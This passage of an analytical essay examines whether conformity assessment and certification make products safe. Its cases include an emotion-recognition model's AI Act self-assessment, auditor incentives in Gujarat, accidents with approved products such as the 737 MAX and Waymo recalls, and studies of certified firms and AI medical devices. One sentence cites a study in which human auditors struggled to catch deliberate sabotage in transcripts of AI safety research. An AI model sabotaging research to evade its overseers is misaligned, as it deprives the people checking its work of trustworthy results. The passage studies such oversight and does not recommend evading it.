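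That conclusion is reasonable, but this example is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The rebuilt network has about 1,700 adjustable weights, while the team's 2025 paper lists 15,640 for the original, so the original may have behaved differently. The low confidence may also come from the training method, which scored the relative sizes of the network's four outputs and ignored their absolute size. Outputs of (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 0) give the same answer and would earn the same score in training, but the usual formula for converting outputs into percentages gives 27% confidence for the first and more than 99.9% for the second.

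It is more informative to compare confidence with accuracy:

| | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −27 points | +10 points |
| Entropy (maximum 1.386) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The baseline's accuracy was about twice its confidence. The improved model is wrong about 32% of the time, but its confidence corresponds to an error rate of 21%. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as a gain in reliability. But anyone who used the confidence to decide when to trust an answer would now trust the model too much, which in a safety product is usually worse than trusting it too little.

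### What the assessment improved and what it accepted

The catalogue's fairness questions, which require comparing groups of people, had a clear effect. The original images had no labels for age, gender or race, so the team estimated them with another program, FairFace, and found that the images were mostly of white people and people in the middle age groups. The team added a third image collection, trained with simulated bad lighting and head coverings, and built a larger network with over 300,000 weights.

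The catalogue's contribution to the higher accuracy is harder to determine. The team measured the 53.9% and the 68.2% on different sets of images, so the 14-point gain doesn't reliably measure the improvement. There was also no second team trying to improve the same model without the catalogue. A larger network and better training would probably have raised accuracy anyway, but developers of an artwork might never have checked accuracy by age and race unless asked.

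These are the improved model's results:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2% |
| Women / men | 69.8% / 66.2% |
| White / Asian / African-American | nearly 70% / 67% / 62% |
| Under 70 | over 68% |
| 70 and over | 45.6% |
| Artificially blurred | 54.9% |

The team judged that the model satisfied the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. For reliability, the model needed more than 60% accuracy. It achieved this overall, but was wrong more than half the time for people aged 70 and over.

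Autischer and colleagues report this as a known limitation. They didn't fix it because they couldn't find more training images of elderly people, and because elderly people aren't the installation's main audience. They add that in other settings, developers would have to fix the problem before certification. They accepted the result for blurred images because whoever runs the installation can keep the camera in focus.

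For an artwork, this is a sensible decision. The lack of images explains why the gap remained but does not make it acceptable. The maker of a fall detector for care homes could also say that recordings of 85-year-olds falling are hard to find. The argument about the audience is better, but it depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines.

The formal finding is also more favourable than the data. It states that the gaps between groups were acceptable in all tested categories, but discusses only gender and race, where the largest gaps were 3.6 and 7.9 points. The age gap was more than 22 points. According to the team, documenting the make-up of the training data and the accuracy for each group, including the 45.6%, satisfied the catalogue's fairness requirements.

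The 60% threshold did little to protect older people, because the team applied it to overall accuracy. Suppose 2% of the test images show people aged 70 or over. If the model got all of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, and it would still pass. Autischer and colleagues don't say who chose the threshold.

The team was assessing its own system, as the AI Act allows many providers of high-risk systems to do. It assessed only two of the six dimensions and left out autonomy and data protection for lack of time, though it had rated them equally risky. Nothing suggests bad faith, since the team published its code and the figures that make its verdict debatable. A company that couldn't sell its product without a pass would have more reason to leave those figures out.

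### Would another assessor notice the problem?

To measure how often assessors miss defects, researchers need systems whose defects they already know. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) came close to creating such systems in *AIReg-Bench*. They used a language model to write 120 extracts from technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and emergency dispatch. For two thirds of the extracts, they steered the model towards a breach of one article of the AI Act. Three reviewers with legal training then rated each extract from 1 (very probably doesn't comply) to 5 (very probably complies).

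The reviewers gave 154 ratings of 4 or 5. The extracts that were meant to comply received only 120 ratings in total, so at least 34 of the 240 ratings for the other extracts (14%) were also 4 or 5. In those cases, either the reviewers overlooked the breach or the language model failed to write a convincing one. The reviewers sometimes disagreed. One extract on credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s.

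Marino and colleagues then gave ten language models the same task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the reviewers' median on 113 of the 120 extracts. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the reviewers on 54% of the extracts and stricter on under 2%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But a model that always agreed with the reviewers would also repeat their mistakes. Neither the model nor the reviewers could discover a poor miss rate that the provider had left out of the documentation.

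Online compliance checkers depend even more on what the provider tells them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools and tested the eight that use questionnaires on descriptions of six systems. The researchers knew each system's legal category but had not planted defects in any of them. Only four of the 12 tools covered the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and none visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The new answer was right, but a provider could object to a correct answer in the same way. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on such tools may create a false sense of compliance.

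Two other experiments used known defects, but in research projects rather than products. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people carried out 104 audits of research records, some of which had been sabotaged. They struggled to catch the sabotage even though they knew to look for it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an experiment with planted flaws, such as test data in the training set. Some auditors received only the finished paper, and others also received the code and logs.

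None of these four studies gave assessors a working product with a known defect. The design with two groups of auditors would suit a study that did. Researchers could take a fall detector that misses 30% of falls, give half the assessors its technical file and the other half both the file and the device, and count how many in each group raise an objection.

### Who pays the auditor

An assessor who notices a defect must also be willing to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid its auditor.

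Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the rest had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
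- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of these plants, while the back-checks found them above it at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The price of an audit helps explain this. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who charged 24,000 had probably skipped some of them.

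Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives the drop as 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where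 it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The 0.21 estimate also relies partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues expect the effect of each rule to depend on the others. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor privately for a good report. Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), it still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks four years later. The trial therefore doesn't show how well Gujarat's system works.

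### From factories to product certification

Product certification often has the same conflict of interest. The maker chooses and pays the certifier, so a lenient certifier may win more business. The trial is strong evidence that this arrangement can corrupt reports and that different incentives can largely correct the problem. It doesn't show that product certifiers file false reports nearly as often as the auditors in Gujarat did. Those auditors had little supervision and charged less than the work cost, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

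Random assignment would also be harder for complex products. Taking readings requires similar skills from one textile plant to the next, but an assessor may need weeks to understand a new AI system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn a client's business.

Back-checks could work even better for software than for factories. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. A second laboratory that runs the same version of a fall detector on the same recorded falls should get almost the same number of misses, so it could easily expose an assessor who had invented the test results. But the number of misses doesn't determine whether the product should pass. Gujarat's limit for particles was fixed at 150 milligrams per cubic metre, whereas the draft AI Act standards largely let the provider choose the limit,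 so two honest assessors may disagree about whether a 30% miss rate is acceptable.

The Gujarat reforms solved the problem of false reports about pollution, which mattered to the people living near the plants. The emotion-recognition team, by contrast, openly published its model's 45.6% accuracy for people over 70, and the model still passed. Paying the team from a central fund would have made no difference unless someone had also set a minimum accuracy for that age group.

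## Accidents and recalls involving approved products

An honest, well-paid assessor can still give people false assurance if the work they check could not have revealed the danger. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance when it isn't warranted. They see it in everyday safety work as well as in accidents examined in hindsight.

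An activity reveals more about a product's safety when dangerous products fail it more often. Suppose one product in ten is dangerous, and a document review passes every safe product and 95% of the dangerous ones. A pass lowers the chance that a product is dangerous from 10% to only about 9.5%. If the review passed just 10% of dangerous products, a pass would lower the chance to about 1%. The developer might work equally hard for either pass and feel equally reassured.

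Bishop (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, suggested that the idea could well apply to a battery fire on a parked Boeing 787 in January 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that Boeing had tested the battery before certification and seen no sign that a failure would spread between cells or cause a fire. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The fleet then had two serious battery events in fewer than 100,000 hours, which would have had about a one in 20,000 chance of happening if Boeing's estimate had been right. In Boston, the failure spread between cells and caused a fire. Boeing's tests had not reproduced the failure that occurred in service.

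Harm from an approved product can have several explanations:

- **Scope:** the harm arose from something that the standard or approval didn't cover.
- **Weak evidence:** the requirement covered the danger, but the people responsible accepted poor evidence that the product met it.
- **Non-compliance:** the maker didn't do what the requirement demanded.

A product can conform to a standard and still be unsafe only if the standard doesn't cover the hazard or the evidence is weak. When a product that never met a requirement fails, the failure isn't evidence against the requirement, though it may be strong evidence against the way someone checked compliance.

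| Case | What applied | Met? | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Federal certification | Yes, according to Boeing and the regulator | Weak evidence |
| PIP breast implants | CE marking | No | Non-compliance |
| Tesla Autopilot | Federal vehicle standards, certified by the maker | Not in dispute | Scope |
| Cruise robotaxi | State permits | Permits held | Weak evidence |
| Waymo and school buses | Audits of two company programmes | Yes, according to the auditor | Scope |

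### A hazard assessment that relied on pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software, and it responded to the false reading as Boeing had designed it to.

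Boeing's hazard assessment rated unintended activation of MCAS "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB reported in September 2019 that the test reproduced only the movement of the tail surface that lowers the nose. It left out the underlying sensor fault, which would also have shaken the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to diagnose, not the several that the crews of the two aircraft faced at once.

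An assumption about human reactions lowered the grade, as with the controllability rating in ISO 26262. If such an assumption is wrong, the product will be less safe than its grade implies, even if every later step is correct.

A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe".

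The case involved misconduct as well as weak evidence. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. Honest answers might have led to better training, but the simulator test would have been just as uninformative if everyone at Boeing had been candid.

### A certificate for implants that didn't conform

People often cite the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) as a certified product that turned out to be dangerous. The implants carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets EU law, and PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had assessed its quality system. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women had received PIP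 implants. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other implants, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

The implants didn't conform because PIP had changed the material. The company hid the change from its auditors, and a French court convicted its founder of fraud. The implants were certified even though they didn't conform, which is a different failure from a conforming product that hurts people. A stricter limit on ruptures would not have prevented the secret substitution.

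The PIP case shows that an auditor could satisfy the normal rules with visits that a dishonest manufacturer could easily prepare for. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that audited PIP, visited the company eight times between November 1998 and January 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to do these things or to visit unannounced, but that it had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device didn't comply.

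The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, including tests of sample products. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, such audits are a good remedy for fraud. They would have made no difference to the 737 MAX, because Boeing built the aircraft to the approved design.

### Drivers who stopped watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, using learned models to interpret camera images. The driver must supervise it. In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves the cars before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but set no performance requirements for systems like Autopilot, so even a correct certificate for a Tesla was no evidence about how safely people would use Autopilot.

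The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and found recurring patterns in 467 of them. In many, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on whether drivers were paying attention were too weak for a system that let them do so little. It said this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do.

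Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had criticised ISO 26262 in 2017 for leaving out much the same danger. Under ISO 21448, developers should consider foreseeable misuse, but following that standard is voluntary in the United States, and NHTSA's finding didn't depend on whether Tesla had done so. The case is therefore good evidence that the mandatory standards left out a serious hazard, but it doesn't show how well ISO 21448 works.

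Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added alerts to keep drivers attentive. When NHTSA closed its investigation four months later, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Some cars had crashed after the update, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily switch it off. Tesla had carried out the recall that the law requires for a safety defect, but this didn't show that drivers had become more attentive.

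### Permits that relied on the company's assurance

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi, which had nobody at the wheel, braked but struck her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise held California permits to run driverless cars and charge passengers. To get a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a company must certify, among other things, that it has tested its vehicles and considers them safe for public roads. The rules don't require the tests to show an injury rate below a set limit, so the company largely decides when the evidence is good enough.

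Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the accident for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Its developers had designed the car to pull over after a side impact, which is often sensible because a stopped car can block traffic. The scenario of a person trapped under the car probably belonged to what ISO 21448 calls area 3, the hazardous scenarios that nobody has considered.

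When Cruise recalled its 950 cars, it estimated that the old software would cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. If $m$ is the average number of miles between such collisions, the chance of seeing none in five million miles is

$$e^{-5{,}000{,}000/m}$$

This gives 61% if $m$ is 10 million and 95% if it is 100 million. So a clean record was the most likely outcome even with the dangerous behaviour in the software, and the DMV would probably have found nothing if it had inspected every mile of that record.

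The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the accident. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Submitting the report was clear non-compliance, but it happened after the woman was hurt, so it doesn't explain her injuries.

By contrast, the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had not received any comparable approval or met any comparable standard. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

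The crash can't show that conformity fails to make products safe. If anything, it supports process requirements, because even a simple hazard workshop would probably have identified the risk that people sometimes cross in the middle of a road.

### Audited programmes and a change to the software

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a recall within about a month after outside audits. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited two of its programmes.

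The first audit covered the programme for managing safety cases. TÜV SÜD reviewed the policies for making claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they applied these policies. It confirmed that the programme followed the guidance of an industry consortium, the AVSC, and satisfied ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. The second audit covered remote assistance, which lets a car request information from a human about unusual situations. TÜV SÜD examined the training, spent several days on site and confirmed that the programme followed AVSC best practice.

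Waymo was deploying an urgent software fix in the same month. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars had stopped and then driven on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The cars already had a feature to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles.
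2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that was waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was blocking the bus.
4. The car then drove past to get out of the way, although the bus was still displaying its signals.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may have been better in most situations. The danger came from combining them. A team that reviewed each against its own specification could easily have approved both.

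The case also shows why a driving record applies only to the version that produced it. NHTSA notes that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Those 100 million miles could not reveal a behaviour that first appeared in the August release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The first known incident occurred on 22 September.

Waymo's processes did much of what they were meant to do. Field monitoring picked up the September incident, engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee approved the fix on 30 October. Every affected car had it by 17 November. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. It left blank the recall form's fields for any federal safety standard involved, so the recall was for a dangerous behaviour, not a breach of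 one of those standards.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and asked the company to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of these incidents happened after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo offered reassurance about software updates. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the fix, since Waymo didn't finish installing it across its fleet until 17 November. Waymo refused to suspend service and said that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

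NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a further incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

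This error occurred in the programme that TÜV SÜD had audited. No training scheme eliminates mistakes, so the error doesn't prove the audit wrong, and the human drivers' behaviour that morning lends some support to Waymo's comparison. But judging the risk to schoolchildren requires knowing how often agents answer such questions wrongly, and an auditor can confirm that the training follows best practice without measuring that rate.

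In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that links to the regulator's filing, reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The inquiry isn't a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often a Waymo car passes a school bus illegally or compare that rate with human drivers'.

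The incidents are compatible with the audits because TÜV SÜD assessed how Waymo manages its safety arguments and remote staff. Waymo's announcement describes no test of how a particular software release behaves near a school bus. It also doesn't date the audits, which may have ended before the August release. Even after that release, an auditor would have learned little about the problem from policies and interviews. The new software's results in simulated encounters with school buses, including ones where the bus stays stopped for a long time, would have been more useful.

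### Later recalls in 2026

The school-bus problem came from one release, but another dangerous behaviour was present for years. NHTSA (2026) reports that in May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems, dating from March 2022 to April 2026, because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, which could cause a loss of control. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles during that period, but very few of those miles may have been on flooded fast roads.

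In June, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,871 Waymo systems that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The recall followed several cases of cars driving past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

In November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, 2026). Within days, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). One concerned closed freeway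 lanes and the other places where people direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

These recalls are weaker evidence about conformity than the school-bus case, because the public accounts don't connect them with a particular standard or audit. They do show that a state regulator restricted a product because of how it behaved on the road. The company's earlier permission to use freeways evidently did not establish that its cars could recognise a closed freeway.

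### Why the cases give no rate

All these cases became known because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often approved products are dangerous. If one scheme has approved 50 products and another 5,000, and five products from each cause serious accidents, the investigation reports may look much the same, although the failure rates are 10% and 0.1%. The reports also wouldn't show whether either scheme prevents harm. If 20% of similar unapproved products cause serious accidents, even the scheme with the 10% rate may be preventing some accidents.

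The number of known cases also depends on how closely products are monitored. The Austin bus in the NTSB's account had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras would probably report fewer violations even if Waymo's cars behaved the same way there. Waymo can also search its cars' recordings, while the maker of a simpler product may never hear about most of its failures.

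Hindsight also distorts explanations of accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators can work backwards to the assumption that failed, but every hazard assessment contains assumptions, and most never cause an accident. To find out whether a poorly tested assumption is a useful warning sign, researchers would also have to examine the assessments of products that have done no harm. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue for a similar change in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, saying that safety research should primarily study work rather than accidents.

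If Boeing and the FAA were right that the 737 MAX complied with the certification rules, this one case shows that complying with them didn't guarantee a safe aircraft. To find out how often compliant products are unsafe, researchers must count all approved products, including those that never appeared in an accident report. Studies of recall rates across many medical devices attempt this.

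## Statistics on certified firms and authorised products

Graydon and Holloway (2015), two NASA researchers who had run a workshop on the question the year before, conclude in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that nobody knows much about whether standards for safety-critical software work. They describe relying on a standard as an experiment in which developers build software to DO-178C or ISO 26262, buyers and regulators accept it because it conforms, and everyone finds out later whether it was safe. The experiment is unplanned because hardly anyone collects the data needed to learn from it.

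A planned experiment would compare the harm from conforming products with the harm from similar products that don't conform. Aviation accidents are too rare for this. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (the predecessor of DO-178C), noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had ascribed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to a software failure. This is an excellent record, but a count of zero can't show which of the standard's objectives matter, or whether Level A software is any safer than Level B. There is also no control group, because airlines don't carry passengers in jets with uncertified software.

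Where companies can choose whether to conform, careful companies are probably more likely both to adopt a standard and to build safe products, so conformity and safety would be correlated even if the standard had no effect. Companies also hold most of the data on defects and may keep it private, in case a competitor copies their methods or someone sues. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could pool the data and remove the names.

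Even the count of zero depends on the definition of a software failure. Daniels observed that in most computer-related incidents with airliners, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The 737 MAX's flight-control software also worked as designed, so a count that includes only departures from requirements could leave out both of the aircraft's crashes.

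Daniels cites one direct comparison of integrity levels, Andy German's automated analysis of avionics code, which found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. An anomaly in code may never cause an accident, so this isn't strong evidence that the extra work at Level A is wasted. Daniels proposed a better test, in which one team would check a piece of open-source software to Level D while another checked the same software to Levels C, B and A in turn. Researchers would then compare the defects found with the effort spent.

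### Certified workplaces

Management standards offer a better chance of a real comparison because there are many certified firms, many similar uncertified firms, and enough workplace injuries to analyse. The studies below measure conformity by whether a firm is certified, and safety by injuries to its own workers.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 isn't about safety, so even a small improvement counts in its favour. Adopters were also far more likely to stay in business, and the survivors grew faster in sales and employment than their matched counterparts. The standard may have helped with all of this, or better-run companies may have been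 more likely to adopt it. Matching can't rule out the second explanation, because it only equalises what researchers can measure.

OHSAS 18001 deals directly with safety at work. It requires a firm to have certain processes and procedures but doesn't limit how many workers may get hurt, so it is a good test of whether process requirements can improve an outcome. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for individual American workplaces. They found that:

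- workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones;
- certification then reduced injury and illness cases by a further 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

The first result is selection and the second is improvement. To separate them, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. These invented figures show how it works:

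| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that never certify | 100 | 75 |
| Workplaces that certify | 80 | 48 |

Certification reduced injuries by 20%. Injuries fell by a quarter even at workplaces that never certified, and if the certified group had merely followed that trend, it would have gone from 80 to 60. It fell to 48, which is 20% lower. The 36% difference in the last column is larger because the certified workplaces were already 20% safer before certification.

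This is the best statistical evidence in favour of process standards, but a Danish study published in the same year found no such improvement. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 that didn't. The adopters' rate of severe accidents was 14% below that of the others two years before certification and 15% below it three years after. The adopters' rate of reportable accidents overall didn't improve relative to the others either.

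A further fall of 20% would have put the Danish adopters about 31% below the control group, outside the 95% confidence interval of 3% to 25%. This makes an effect as large as the American one less plausible, but doesn't rule it out, because the starting figure is also uncertain. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the adopters may have improved while preparing for certification. In that case, some of what looks like selection in their data would be an effect of the standard, and a study that started its comparison after that preparation would miss it.

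A buyer choosing a supplier can ignore selection and reasonably prefer a certified firm in either country, because certified workplaces are safer on average, whatever the reason. Selection does matter to a legislator who makes certification compulsory. Careless firms will then have certificates too, so the only gain is the improvement that certification itself causes. The AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, so the safer record of firms that volunteered for a standard is a poor guide to what the requirement will achieve.

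NOSA, a South African safety organisation, rated companies partly on their injury records. Its auditors also scored each company on about 300 components. The component on stacking goods, for example, limited the height of a stack to three times its shortest base. To get five stars, a company needed a score of at least 91% and no more than one disabling incident per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly one a year for every 100 workers. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, found that companies with more stars had fewer fatal and permanently disabling injuries in 1997–1999. This finding is partly circular, because a company with many injuries couldn't get a high rating.

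Hedlund calls the rating a sound but imperfect predictor, and also found some evidence that companies with poor attitudes to safety could deceive the auditors. Eisner and Leger had earlier been much more critical of similar ratings in South African mines, where they found no correlation between a mine's stars and its accident rate. They also suspected that competition for stars had led mines to underreport injuries, since reported injuries fell while deaths did not. The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to any study that relies on employers' own injury records.

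These results apply only partly to machine learning products. A factory that adopts a safety management system learns about its failures quickly, because the injured people work there. The maker of a pedestrian detector may never hear about a near miss on a road in another country, so its safety reviews have much less information to draw on. A management standard might still help such a firm, especially if it requires the firm to collect reports from the field, but we can't estimate the size of that benefit from the workplace studies.

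### Devices that regulators authorised

For medical devices, researchers can compare products instead of firms. In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Hwang and colleagues compared European and American approval by following 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that had received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. For high-risk devices, the US generally required evidence that the device was effective, while the EU required evidence that it was safe and performed as intended.

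| | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| Approved first in the EU | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| Approved first in the US | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After adjustment for differences between the devices, those approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). Every device in the study had passed an approval regime, so the study compares two forms of conformity, using alerts and recalls as a proxy for safety. The result suggests that approval requirements can matter a great deal. However, makers may have launched their riskier devices in Europe first because approval was easier there. The EU has since replaced those rules with its 2017 regulation, so the result describes only the earlier system.

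Most AI-enabled devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route. As *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains, the maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, which may itself have had little clinical testing. The maker doesn't need to test the device prospectively on patients. Some makers do clinical tests anyway, so researchers can check whether the tested devices turn out better.

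Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall.

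Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The timing of the study may explain part of that difference. Many AI devices were recent, and if the FDA cleared a device in early 2024, any recall by November came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues list the short follow-up of newer devices as a limitation. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

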